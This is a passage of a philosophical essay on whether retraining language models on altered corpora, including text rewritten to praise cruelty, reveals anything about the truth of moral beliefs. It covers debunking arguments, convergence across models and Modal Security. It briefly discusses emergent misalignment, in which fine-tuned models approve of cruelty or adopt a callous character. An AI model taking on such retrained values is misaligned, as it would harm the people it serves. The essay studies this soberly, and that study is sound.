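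This method works only if the relevant concept is already prominent in the pretrained model, so the results suggest that these models learned a distinction close to the one people draw with moral words. But coherence cannot show that the distinction is correct. Krestnikov's models did not favor correct algebra over an equally common, consistent false rule, and the algorithm might recover reversed labels just as well from a model trained on reversed practices. Coherence also cannot show that the distinction is moral, because labels based on what most people approve of would presumably match many of the human answers too.

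### Three changes behind the same answer

When a retrained model answers that mocking a crying child is not wrong, there are at least three possible explanations. Its word "wrong" may express a new concept, it may have kept the old concept and reached a new verdict, or it may have adopted a character and be producing what a callous person would say. Some cases of emergent misalignment may be less like a change of moral view than like a novelist writing a cruel character's lines without approving of cruelty. *Tracing Moral Foundations* mentions earlier evidence of "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

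It is especially hard to tell a model's beliefs from those of a character it is playing when the model has only been pretrained. It learned to continue text by all kinds of writers, so every answer is in somebody's voice. The nearest thing to a belief is probably a verdict that stays the same across many voices when the prompt doesn't indicate what the speaker thinks. Some models may have no such verdict on some questions, and in those cases the experimenter should not count a changed answer as a flip.

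No published study seems to have separated the three changes. The measurements in this table are proposals, and the predictions use practical role to determine whether the concept is still the same.

| Proposed measurement | New concept | Old concept, new verdict | Adopted character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about blame, apologies and choices | These answers stay the same although "wrong" has moved | They reverse along with "wrong" | They reverse only in some voices |
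| Vary the speaker and the setting | New usage persists | New verdict persists | Old verdict often returns |
| Compare "wrong" with related concepts inside the network | Its relations to "rude", "illegal" and "blame" change | These relations stay, but some acts change sides | Little changes outside the character |
| Give both models the same evidence and arguments | They may stay apart | They may move closer | The result depends on the voice |

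Questions about blame and choice can test whether "wrong" has kept its practical role. Suppose that "wrong" flips for 40 of 100 acts. The experimenter also asks, without using moral words, whether the person should apologize and which of two acts to choose. If these answers reverse for 38 of the 40 acts, the word has kept its role, but if they reverse for only 3, it has probably lost it. The questions about choice are necessary because a model could learn that people in its corpus blame kindness, yet still not choose cruelty. Choices may depend on partly different mechanisms from verdicts, though. In the study of attention heads, removing the ten heads affected choices between two options more than removing any of the random sets did, but only in about half of the models.

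The experimenter should put the question in a letter, a textbook and a conversation, and describe speakers whose age, job and manner have nothing to do with cruelty. Asking the model to play a kind person would not help, since someone who sincerely approves of cruelty could also play that part. The tests of belief depth would be useful, especially further training on a related task, because a character the model is only playing may be easier to dislodge than a verdict that many of its other beliefs depend on.

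*Relations between concepts.* Two networks trained from scratch have no common coordinates, so a direction found in one cannot be used in the other. A researcher can instead measure the angles between concepts within each network and compare those angles across networks. These comparisons may still be noisy. When Reblitz-Richardson derived directions for the same moral category in the same model from two different sets of sentences, the cosines between the matching directions were only 0.07 to 0.21. The experimenter should therefore use identical sentences for every model, include manners and prudence as controls, and train several seeds on the same corpus to see how much the angles vary. Fine-tuned copies are easier to compare with their originals. For six of the seven pretrained models in the study of attention heads, the pattern of effects across heads correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 with the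 pattern in the fine-tuned version.

*Evidence and arguments.* This test adapts Väyrynen's idea of convergence. If two models disagree on d₀ questions before reading the same material and d₁ afterwards, their convergence is

c = (d₀ − d₁) / d₀

If disagreements fall from 40 to 10, convergence is 0.75. Because models often yield to any confident argument, the experimenter should also measure how far they converge on answers that everyone knows to be false. Only convergence beyond that level would suggest a common subject. If the models still disagree, they may have different concepts, or they may be like the two communities in *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth*, which share a subject but never agree.

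Even if all four measurements worked, they could not show which criterion is correct. They might show that, for a model trained on reversed practices, "wrong" has the same practical role but different acts regulate its use. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the concept was the same. The experimenter could publish two flip rates for such models, one that counts these flips as conflicting verdicts and one that excludes them.

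## Does dependence on the corpus count against a moral belief?

When a researcher trains a model on text rewritten to praise cruelty, and the model then approves of cruelty, it is tempting to reason as follows:

- The researcher changed the moral text, and the model's verdict changed with it.
- The moral facts stayed the same.
- So the original model's verdict tracked the text and not the moral facts.

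The same reasoning would discredit most of what models get right. Suppose the researcher instead rewrites every account of the battle of Waterloo so that Napoleon wins, and changes all the later books to fit. The retrained model will answer that he won, but nobody would conclude that the original model had no good basis for answering that he lost. The outcome determined what the soldiers saw, their letters and dispatches informed historians, and the model learned from what the historians wrote. The researcher interfered only with the last of these steps, so the result shows nothing about the earlier ones.

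The original answer can meet both modal conditions, sensitivity and safety. It is sensitive because if Napoleon had won, honest writers would have recorded a victory, and a model trained on their books would have answered accordingly. The rewritten corpus doesn't show what would have happened if he had won, because it represents a situation in which he lost and somebody falsified the books. The answer is also safe because several armies and governments kept their own records, and nobody could easily have falsified them all.

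A model that answered "Napoleon lost" whatever its books contained would be in a worse position, because it would have given the same answer if he had won. When a model can learn about something only from text, its answers can't track the facts unless they depend on the text. A realist can therefore accept that moral verdicts track the text and add that the text tracks moral truth, provided the people who wrote it had some reliable way of finding that truth. (If basic moral truths could not have been different, the realist can't claim that people would then have written something else, but can still claim that they could not easily have gone wrong.)

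### How much a changed verdict should change our minds

Bayes' theorem shows how weak the tempting argument is. Let K be the hypothesis that the original model's verdicts carry moral knowledge, meaning that the writers mostly knew the answers and training passed them on. Let N be the hypothesis that the verdicts carry no such knowledge, and E the result that they reverse when a researcher reverses the moral passages. Then

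P(K | E) / P(N | E) = [P(K) / P(N)] × [P(E | K) / P(E | N)]

The last fraction measures how strongly E favors one hypothesis over the other. Training rewards a model for predicting its text whichever hypothesis is true, so E is probable on both. Knowledge in the original corpus does little to stop a model from learning the altered text, since Krestnikov's models learned consistent false algebra about as readily as correct algebra when both were equally common.

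With invented numbers, let E have a probability of 0.90 if K is true and 0.95 if N is true. Someone who began by thinking K and N equally probable should then give K a probability of

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

Someone who began at 10% ends at about 9.5%, and someone who began at 99.9%, as most of us would about Waterloo, stays at 99.9%. Training more copies doesn't help much, because it makes us surer that E is true without making E better evidence of whether the writers knew anything.

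Other results could be more informative. The probabilities in this table are also invented, and each row starts from 50%.

| Result | Probability if K | Probability if N | Probability of K afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict reverses with the moral passages | 0.90 | 0.95 | 49% |
| The verdict survives the reversal | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% |
| The verdict changes with an irrelevant feature of the text | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% |

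### Evidence that would discriminate better

*How easily the record could have been different.* If we ignore the mistakes a model makes despite having a correct record, the chance that it gives a false answer is roughly

P(false record) × P(model follows a false record)

Retraining on reversed text measures only the second factor, the chance that the model gives a false answer if the record is false. Suppose this is 0.95 both for who won the Battle of Waterloo and for a moral question, such as whether parents may choose a child's spouse. If the chance that historians would record the wrong winner was one in 10,000, the chance of a false answer about the battle is about 0.0001. If the chance that the moral record would favor the wrong side was 30%, the chance of a false verdict is 0.285. The experiment gives the same result in both cases. The difference comes entirely from the first factor,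 which only the study of history could estimate. Historians might ask, for instance, whether a moral reform depended on one narrow vote or had many separate causes.

A researcher could leave all the arguments about a practice in the corpus, but give its critics clean text and its defenders badly scanned text, then do the reverse. If the model's verdict always matched the side with the cleaner text, it would depend on scan quality, which is irrelevant to the moral question. This would count against K by showing a fault in how the model learns, without casting doubt on the writers. We could learn more about the human record by testing a feature of the writers themselves, such as whether they made money from the practice.

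A model's moral verdict may draw support from the non-moral content of its corpus. Old texts about imprisoning debtors describe prisoners falling ill and families going hungry, and also contain opinions about whether this was just. A researcher could reverse the opinions and leave the descriptions alone. If the retrained model still condemned the practice, the descriptions and what the model had learned about suffering from other texts would probably be supporting its verdict. The researcher could then also rewrite the descriptions so that the prisons were comfortable and the families well fed. A verdict that depends on the relevant facts should change, as with the invented plant tolwort.

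This last test has two weaknesses. First, prejudice can affect writers' descriptions as well as their opinions, so a corpus that portrays a minority as dirty and dangerous could support a hostile verdict even with every hostile opinion removed. Second, neither this test nor the one with tolwort can show that the basic principle behind a verdict is true.

### Irrelevant influences on human beliefs

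People often dismiss a belief by pointing to the believer's upbringing. DiPaolo and Simpson, in *The Origin of Belief*, give the example of telling someone that they would not support the Labour Party if trade unionists hadn't raised them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a similar worry about one of his own beliefs. He chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961, and later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction between kinds of truth that Harvard graduates tended to reject. Both groups had access to the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

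Explaining what caused a belief does not always count against it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. This memory is also his reason for the belief. If the people who wrote a corpus had moral knowledge, "the model only answers that because of its corpus" may likewise identify a good reason for the answer.

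Cohen thought that a hypothetical twin, raised to tolerate inequality, should trouble him as much as a real one. White replied that such a twin is no evidence at all, because people are fallible and someone could always disagree with Cohen, whether he is right or wrong. This is also the point of the Bayesian comparison, and it applies to a model trained on reversed norms. The researcher built that model to disagree, so it would have disagreed whether or not the original verdict was true.

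However, Mogensen (2014) argues in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* that some disagreement matters even if it never happens. In one of his examples, you are at dinner with 17 experts in mental arithmetic and work out your share of the bill as $43. You correctly foresee that they will all arrive at $45, so before they do, you use a mind-changing ray gun to make them agree with you. Nobody ever disagrees with you, but you should be no more confident than if they had. Mogensen calls such disagreement "arbitrarily absent", because only something irrelevant to the question prevented it. In another example, a volcanic eruption millions of years ago prevented the rise of a populous society that would have rejected a common philosophical intuition.

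A retrained model might show us what such absent people would have thought. But the researcher would have to know roughly what they would have written, and mechanically reversing existing text doesn't reveal that. It also matters why two parties disagree. Mogensen points out that if you know someone disagrees with you only because they haven't read the latest research, you need not change your mind. We have even better reason to dismiss a model's contrary answers if we know they result from training on text that a program falsified.

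Mogensen believes that whenever learning about an arbitrary influence undermines a belief, it does so either because others disagree or because it is arbitrary that they don't. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, people who found this out would have reason to doubt their beliefs even though nobody disagreed. Vavova thinks that evidence of an irrelevant influence is worrying when it gives us good reason, independent of the belief in question, to think we are mistaken. In one example, you read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to bias half of the participants, but not which half. You can't reassure yourself by reasoning that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the unbiased half.

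Retraining sometimes puts us in that participant's position, since a high flip rate among models trained on equally good samples of human writing is an independent reason for doubt. Flips caused by training on a reversed corpus give no such reason, because we know that somebody tampered with the corpus.

A change that gives no such independent reason need not be damaging, even if its cause is morally irrelevant. In *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, Demaree-Cotton argues that a moral belief doesn't have a defective origin just because it would have been different without some irrelevant factor, an assumption she once relied on. Suppose an experimenter makes you angry about something unrelated and then asks you to judge a story. The anger makes you take the task seriously, so you think carefully about who suffered and whether it was unjust, and conclude that the main character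 acted wrongly. In a cheerful mood, you would have daydreamed and seen nothing wrong. Your belief depends on your mood, but it is still justified because you reached it by careful thought.

Debunkers need to show how a factor influences a belief, and not only how much. Otherwise their argument would apply to every moral belief anyone has, since all of them depend on countless accidents of birth, health and experience. Changing the corpus can also affect a model's verdict in several ways. It might teach the model new facts about an act, make it notice a victim it would have overlooked, or lead it to copy whichever opinion appears more often. Only the last looks like a defect, and we can't tell from how often verdicts flip which of them happened.

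The anger analogy works because we recognize careful attention to suffering and injustice as a good way to form moral beliefs. But a debunker who doubts all moral beliefs may not accept this.

### The objection that moral testimony has no independent check

The Waterloo parallel assumes that moral writing is the same kind of testimony as historical writing, and a debunker can deny this. Historians can check earlier accounts of who won the battle against orders and casualty lists from both sides, and against the musket balls and bones that archaeologists dig up. These checks let us start with such a high probability that the books are right. Apparently, we can check moral writers only by using other moral judgments. Street, in a passage that Baker-Hytch quotes, compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

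Sarah McGrath makes a related argument about disagreement between people. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, she assumes that we should weigh the opinions of our epistemic peers equally with our own. Epistemic peers are people as intelligent and well informed on a subject as we are. She also assumes that we should treat everyone as a peer on moral questions, because we have no independent way to identify better judges. If this is right, a corpus that contains both defenders and critics of a practice gives us no reason to prefer either group, and the model's verdict may reflect only which group wrote more.

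This objection is serious, but it doesn't depend on the retraining experiment. It is a reason to assign K a low probability before anyone trains a model.

One answer is that the demand for an independent check is too strong. Vavova contrasts two principles. The first requires us to revise a belief if we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken. The second requires us to revise it if we lack good independent reason to think we are not mistaken, and Vavova rejects it because it leads to general scepticism. The checks on history depend on eyesight, memory and reasoning, and we can't establish that these are reliable without using them. In one of Vavova's examples, everything a person believes rests on a single belief. If they set that belief aside, they have nothing left to help them judge whether it is mistaken.

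The debunker can reply that morality is not like this, because someone who sets aside every moral belief still has physics, history and common sense. These can sometimes show that a method is bad, as they do with tossing a coin, but in that case we know the chance of error. To show that moral writers were probably mistaken, rather than just unchecked, the debunker needs a similar estimate for them. The fact that models copy the writers' texts does not provide one. The debunker would come closer by showing that models trained on corpora that could easily have existed reach many different verdicts.

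Another answer is that much moral knowledge needs no experts. People defer to experts on many subjects but are suspicious of taking moral views on trust, which McGrath presents as a puzzle for realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes this suspicion to the general oddity of deferring to someone no better placed than oneself. That explanation is compatible with people having moral knowledge. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, observes that nearly everyone knows there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring people and in favor of keeping promises. Similarly, hardly anyone needs an expert to add single-digit numbers. If Cholbi is right, a corpus can be a good source on simple moral questions even though nobody has checked its writers' credentials. But a debunker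 will deny that these widely shared beliefs are knowledge, and Cholbi's observation doesn't answer that.

Realists could also check moral advice against how people's lives go. If people who follow a piece of advice end up with fewer quarrels and more friends, that seems to be evidence for the advice. However, counting those results as an improvement is itself a value judgment. The check might persuade people who already accept that judgment, but it would not persuade a debunker who doubts all value judgments.

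A more promising answer for particular questions is to look for non-moral signs that one group of writers was better placed to judge than another. Ben Sherman points out in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that even McGrath accepts that opponents of slavery such as William Wilberforce could reasonably think they had an epistemic advantage over its defenders. Sherman argues that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can now make similar claims. For slavery, a plausible sign is that many defenders profited from it. We can establish this from account books without assuming that slavery is wrong.

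A retraining experiment could use such signs. A researcher would divide a period's writing on slavery by whether the writers had money invested in slavery, match the two sets for date, region and kind of text, and train several models on each. If the models trained on the investors' writing defended slavery and the others condemned it, we would have some independent reason to distrust the defense, since financial interest tends to distort judgment on other subjects. A debunker could accept this result and still hold that the critics' judgments had no connection with moral truth either, because removing one source of error does not show that what remains is reliable.

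## Does agreement across retrained models support moral beliefs, including human ones?

Suppose researchers trained one model on classical Chinese writing, another on medieval Arabic texts and a third on English novels, and all three gave the answer that it is wrong to betray a guest. This would seem to support moral realism, because when very different starting points lead to the same answer, one natural explanation is that they all led to the truth.

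In *Awesome Evidence for Morality*, the blogger hazemhasan presents agreement of this kind as obtainable evidence for objective morality. In one imagined case, developers build AI philosophers in several different ways, and the AIs all conclude that eating animals is bad. In another, researchers simulate the minds of very different animals, such as an octopus, raise their intelligence to human level or beyond, and find that their moral intuitions match. The blogger thinks such agreement is more likely if moral facts exist than if they don't, so finding it should somewhat raise our confidence that they do, though it wouldn't be proof.

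This turns a familiar objection to realism around. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, reports that many philosophers accept a "Convergence Thesis", on which moral realism is false if there are fundamental moral disagreements. A disagreement is fundamental if it would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the relevant non-moral facts. The thesis doesn't imply that realism is true if everyone agrees. But anyone who would lose confidence in realism (R) on finding disagreement should gain some on finding agreement (A), because their present confidence has to be an average of the two:

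P(R) = P(A) × P(R | A) + P(not A) × P(R | not A)

Finding agreement may raise confidence in moral realism only slightly. If someone thinks realism is 50% likely and agreement is 90% likely, and would give up realism entirely on finding disagreement, then finding agreement should raise their confidence in realism only to 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%. There are several reasons to expect agreement among language models whether or not there are moral truths.

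### Other explanations of agreement

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that eight existing models reasoned about ethics in broadly similar ways, though they didn't always give the same answers. They all recognized the famous dilemmas and named the relevant philosophical traditions. This agreement is unsurprising because the models learned from much of the same text.

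Editors of ancient texts have long faced this problem. If fifty manuscripts descend from one lost copy, an editor treats them as a single witness to what the author wrote, since they all repeat that copy's mistakes. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each model has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If n models answer independently and all agree, the probability that they are right is

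0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 0.3ⁿ)

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that they are all repeating one source, which also has a 70% chance of being right.

| Models that agree | Probability they are right, if certainly independent | Probability they are right, with a 10% chance of one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 88.5% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 76.1% |
| 20 | Over 99.99% | 70.2% |

In the last column, agreement among 20 models is worth less than agreement among four. Independent models that are each right 70% of the time would almost never all agree, so unanimity mostly indicates that they share a source. (If each were right 99% of the time, unanimity would be much less suspicious.)

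A debunker will object to the 70%. If each model is no better than a coin toss on moral questions, the probability that a shared answer is right stays at 50% however many models agree. The convergence argument therefore needs the premise that models, or the people who wrote their texts, have some access to moral truth. Moral realism alone doesn't imply this premise, since someone who believes in moral facts that nobody can detect has no more reason to expect agreement than someone who believes in none.

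Similar moral answers can have a common source without coming from the same sentences. Farid and colleagues compared 13 models in six languages and found that their reasons were much more alike than their verdicts. When they traced one model's answers to its training text, the matching documents differed considerably between languages, so copying the same passages can't explain the similar reasons. They conclude that similar moral ideas can emerge from different, often local, sources. But each model learned from several languages at once, and what it learned from English may affect its answers in Arabic. Ruling this out would require training a separate model for each language, and people would still have written all the text.

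Varying the design of the network doesn't remove the common source either. Reblitz-Richardson found that the relations between moral categories were similar in models of different designs and sizes, and attributed the pattern to the statistics of the training text. The pattern did not show the division that the psychological theory behind the categories predicts, between values that protect individuals and values that bind groups together. That test was weak, since there are only ten ways to split six categories into two groups of three, and even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten. Still, if different networks learn the same pattern because it is in the text, their agreement adds little to the evidence from the text itself. The networks also share a training objective, which rewards them for repeating whatever mistakes their texts have in common.

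Agreement could also arise because certain rules help groups cooperate, a possibility hazemhasan raises. Groups whose members trade, share food or raise children together do better if they have rules against stealing and breaking promises. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "good trick" for an obvious solution to a recurring problem, one that intelligent creatures are likely to find for themselves. If people everywhere cover their heads in strong sun, for example, that needs no special evolutionary explanation. A rule against harming others indiscriminately may also be a good trick, in which case even minds with no common history would tend to adopt it.

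A naturalist realist can accept that cooperation explains the agreement, since learning which rules meet human needs may be a way of learning moral truths. A non-naturalist can't say this as easily and should look for agreement that cooperation doesn't explain, for instance about animals, future generations or foreigners too weak to retaliate. But traditions probably differ most on these questions.

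Finally, separate traditions can make the same mistake. Nearly all premodern astronomers thought that the sun moved around a stationary earth, because that is how it looks from the ground. Models trained separately on Chinese and Latin texts from before Copernicus would probably agree on this error. Moral writing may have a similar fault. In most ancient civilizations, the people who could write came largely from the upper ranks, and few were women or slaves. If models trained on texts from several such civilizations all approved of strict social hierarchy, the writers' social position would be a more obvious explanation than moral truth.

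### What independence would require

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if the people who wrote their training texts had no teachers in common and no shared reason to make the same mistake. There are few such cases in history. Only four Maya books survive from before the Spanish conquest, far too little text to train a model. Classical Chinese and Latin literature are much larger and developed with little contact, so agreement between models trained on them would at least rule out some explanations. If a model trained only on Chinese texts from before Christianity arrived condemned euthanasia as firmly as one trained on modern English texts, this would weaken Singer's explanation that the verdict comes from Christian influence. Both traditions could still reflect a bias in human nature.

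Generating the text wouldn't avoid this problem, because a language model writing the literature of an imaginary civilization draws on the human writing it learned from. Telling it to invent unfamiliar customs doesn't remove what it has absorbed about pain, friendship and blame, and human novelists would have the same difficulty.

A more radical approach would be to simulate simple creatures that compete for resources and develop their own signals, then train a model on those signals. The training data would contain no human text, but human choices would still shape it. The researcher decides what the creatures need, how they can hurt each other and whether they benefit from cooperating. If they develop rules against theft only in simulations where theft harms the group, their agreement results from the researcher's settings. The researcher also has to decide which signal means "wrong", and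 would most likely pick the one that resembles human condemnation.

The more independent a corpus is of human writing, the stronger the evidence that agreement would provide, but the harder it is to show that the model has a moral concept at all. A model trained on the signals of simulated creatures might produce one signal before an attack and another before sharing food, yet there might be no fact about whether it agrees with us that betrayal is wrong.

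### Darwin's bees

All existing corpora come from a single species, so retraining can vary the culture recorded in the text but not the writers' evolutionary history. Street could therefore count a moral judgment that survived every change of corpus as support for her debunking argument, since she cites judgments that are common across times and cultures as evidence that natural selection shaped them.

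Darwin imagined varying something that retraining leaves unchanged, the social instincts behind human morality. He thought any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to ours, but its conscience might approve of very different acts, just as different animals find different things beautiful. In *Descent of Man*, he wrote that if people lived under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

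The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected in 1872 that a superior bee would look for a milder way to limit the population. He was making a small convergence argument, since he assumed that reflection would lead intelligent bees toward something like human morality. Darwin answered in a note to a later edition that many human societies had limited their numbers by killing baby girls, so there was little reason to expect a milder method. Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, complained that the bees' principles would reverse social duty. Darwin replied that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community. On his view, bees and humans could have moral senses with the same general function and still disagree about murder.

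A researcher could write novels and sermons as if by these bee-people, praising sisters who killed their brothers, and a model trained on these texts would presumably approve of the killings. But the model's approval would not show that natural selection could have produced people who wrote such books, or that those people would have kept these views after thinking about them.

An experimenter can change a corpus and hold everything else fixed, but nobody can rerun human evolution with our ancestors living like bees to see what their descendants would believe. Training a model is no substitute, because natural selection acted on the writers' ancestors long before anyone wrote the corpus.

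### How much does culture explain?

Retraining bears more directly on how far moral beliefs depend on cultural transmission. This matters because Street gives biology the larger role, whereas *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* argues that scientists and philosophers who study the evolution of morality mostly think culture is the main influence on the content of moral norms. One of their reasons is that attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed within centuries or even decades, much too fast for natural selection.

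According to the paper, Street may also have chosen convenient examples. The belief that we should care for our children is widespread and useful for reproduction, but many people also believe that racism is deplorable and that future generations matter, and it is hard to see how these beliefs would have helped our ancestors reproduce. Believing that men may philander or kill their stepchildren might have helped some of them reproduce, but such beliefs are uncommon. Street can reply that culture has led people away from their evolved tendencies, but this reply requires independent evidence that selection favored those tendencies.

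One possible source of evidence is the theory of kin selection. By Hamilton's rule, selection favors helping a relative when

rB − C > 0

where r is the genetic relatedness of the two animals, B the benefit to the relative and C the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. The rule therefore sometimes predicts conflict within families, and it concerns what animals do, whereas Street needs an explanation of what people believe. Evidence of universal beliefs is also thin. Most societies restrict harm in some way, but they differ greatly over whom one may harm and when, and experiments with economic games in many societies have found wide variation in how people share and reciprocate.

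Joyce's hypothesis that humans evolved a distinct moral sense has different problems. He relied on research by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, which found that American children can tell moral rules from conventions at about age three. If all children could do this early, the ability would look more like an evolved capacity. But other studies found that it emerged much later, sometimes only in the late teens, and people in different cultures make the distinction differently. Indian participants in one study treated rules about food and clothing as moral, while Americans treated them as conventional. One review also identified cues in children's surroundings from which they could learn the distinction.

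Language models can test a version of that last suggestion. They begin training without an evolved moral sense, yet existing models can usually classify a phrase as concerning morality, etiquette or prudence. Some learners can therefore acquire the distinction from text alone, which weakens any argument that people must have been born with it. The evidence is limited because a model is trained on far more language than any child hears, and the text may contain the distinction only because its writers were born with it. A better experiment would use a corpus of about the size and kind that a young child encounters.

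Training separate models on the writings of different societies could show whether cultural transmission would be enough to produce a moral belief, and how much the resulting beliefs vary between cultures. But a model gets all its moral content from text, so the experiment can't measure what share of a person's moral beliefs comes from culture.

Debunkers could use such a result to replace Street's evolutionary story with a cultural one. They would then have to show that cultural transmission doesn't track moral truth, which *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* argues is far from obvious. People may prefer to learn views that are consistent and well supported, and good learners may tend to gain influence and pass on what they know. Social learning has worked well in science and mathematics. The paper adds that realists still need a credible account of how human morality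 evolved, even if the debunkers' accounts fail.

### Replaying evolution in bacteria

Mogensen thinks debunking arguments fail if they rely only on the point that selection did not favor true moral beliefs, but that a different evolutionary argument succeeds. This second argument starts from the suggestion that our moral outlook reflects accidents of our ancestry, much as a whale's tail is horizontal because whales descend from mammals that lived on land. To assess that suggestion, we would like to know whether evolution would produce the same outlook if it started again.

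The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked this about life in general. He imagined replaying the tape of life, thought nothing like humans would evolve again, and regretted that nobody could perform the experiment. Biologists have since performed it on a small scale, mostly with microbes. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews 51 studies and describes the best-known experiment, which began in 1988 with 12 identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Each day researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh medium, and every 500 generations they freeze samples they can revive later.

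After more than 65,000 generations, all 12 populations grew faster and had larger cells than their ancestor. Many had mutations in the same genes, though rarely the same mutations. But only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after more than 31,000 generations. Blount and colleagues describe how researchers revived samples of this population from 16 points in its history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. The ability reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutation had probably made it possible.

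Each of the main designs in this field has a counterpart in retraining.

| Experiment with microbes | Counterpart with models |
|---|---|
| Identical populations evolve in identical conditions | Train on the same corpus with new seeds |
| Revive frozen samples from different times and let them evolve again | Restart training from copies saved at different times |
| Populations with different histories adapt to the same new conditions | Train on different corpora, then fine-tune on the same material |

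Nobody seems to have used the second design to study moral verdicts. It could show when a model becomes likely to end up with a particular verdict, and which texts it was trained on just beforehand.

In the third design, populations often reach similar levels of fitness in their new environment but still differ genetically because of their different histories. They are less likely to converge the longer they have been apart. Whether evolution repeats itself therefore depends partly on what counts as the same result. If this held for morality too, selection might repeatedly produce cooperation, but with different beliefs about what cooperation requires, much as Darwin supposed.

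A later experiment shows that an outcome can depend on history and still be predictable. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, kept five populations of bacteria for six years without new food. Excluding bacteria with unusually high mutation rates, about 88% of the mutations fell in places that had mutated in at least two populations, and those places made up under 6% of the genome. Yet about a third of these places showed signs that a mutation there depended on one elsewhere, or made another more likely. If the earlier mutation is very likely, so is the one that depends on it. Debunkers who show that a moral belief depended on some event in our ancestry must therefore also show that the event could easily not have happened.

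Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, doubts that these results from bacteria extend to all living things. The experiments cover few generations in simple environments, whereas animals evolve among many other species in changing conditions. Some major steps, such as the origin of the structures that power complex cells, might take thousands or millions of years to repeat. The same may be true of human moral thinking, which evolved over a very long time in a long-lived species.

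Model experiments could therefore provide evidence about the causal premise of a cultural debunking argument, but not about the premise that different selection pressures would have given us different moral beliefs. This limit gives realists little support. Isserow (2018) argues in *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* that we currently lack the evidence to choose between accounts of moral evolution that debunk our beliefs and accounts that don't, and that this lack of evidence may itself be a reason for moral scepticism.

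## If a moral belief is safe and sensitive, is the debunking argument answered?

Suppose a researcher trains 299 models on slightly different corpora, and all of them answer that it is wrong to torture an animal for fun. The true flip rate is then probably below 1%, so if the verdict is true, it is also safe. Most moral realists would also call it sensitive, if only trivially, because they think such a truth could not have been different. A debunker may still object that the wrongness of torture had nothing to do with the verdict. The force of this objection depends on whether evidence can undermine a belief without casting doubt on its safety or sensitivity.

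### Modal Security

Clarke-Doane and Baras defend the view that it can't. Their principle, Modal Security, is this:

*If evidence E undermines someone's belief that p, then E gives them reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive, or reason to doubt that it is safe.*

Doubt about either condition is enough, but the principle doesn't imply that every such doubt undermines a belief. For example, you might learn that a mad scientist once rolled a six on a die and would have put your brain in a vat on any other roll. You could easily have been wrong about having hands, but you needn't stop believing you have them.

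Clarke-Doane and Baras offer two motivations. One is that undermining evidence doesn't show that a belief is false, so it must show that the belief lacks some other important feature. Safety and sensitivity are leading candidates because many epistemologists think knowledge requires one or the other. If a justified belief that is safe and sensitive counts as knowledge, it is hard to see what other important feature the evidence could show it lacks.

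The other motivation is that the principle fits the standard examples. If you learn that a pill gave you a belief at random, you have reason to doubt that the belief is safe. Klenk (2022), in *Debunking, Epistemic Achievement, and Undermining Defeat*, gives an example for sensitivity. A factory visitor believes that the objects on a conveyor belt are red because they look red, then learns that a red light is shining on them. The objects would have looked red whatever their color, so the visitor has reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive.

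### How the principle blocks debunking

Debunkers usually offer as evidence some version of the claim that the best explanation of our moral beliefs does not imply that they are true. Clarke-Doane and Baras call this claim Harman's Thesis, after the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Take the belief that it is wrong to cause pain that benefits nobody, and suppose that this is a basic moral truth if it is true at all. The argument then runs as follows.

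1. Harman's Thesis does not rebut the belief. Even debunkers agree that it is no evidence that causing such pain is fine.
2. By Modal Security, the thesis can therefore undermine the belief only by giving us reason to doubt that the belief is safe *if true*, or that it is sensitive *if true*.
3. A true belief is unsafe if its content could easily have been false. Harman's Thesis gives no reason to think that moral truths could easily have been different.
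4. A true belief is also unsafe if we could easily have believed the opposite. The thesis gives no reason to think this either, and debunkers often suggest that evolution was bound to give us such beliefs.
5. If the belief is true, it is necessarily true, and so trivially sensitive on the standard account. Allowing impossible worlds would count equally against beliefs about chairs.
6. So Harman's Thesis does not undermine the belief.

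Clarke-Doane points out an irony in step 4. The more inevitable a debunker makes a belief look, the safer it is if true. One can put this in terms of objective chances. A basic moral truth p is necessary, so Pr(p) = 1. If evolution was also nearly certain to make us believe it, then

Pr(p and B(p)) = Pr(B(p)) ≈ 1

If 98% of the ways evolution could have gone would have led us to believe p, we had a 98% chance of believing p and being right. Like a low flip rate, this reassures only someone who already accepts p.

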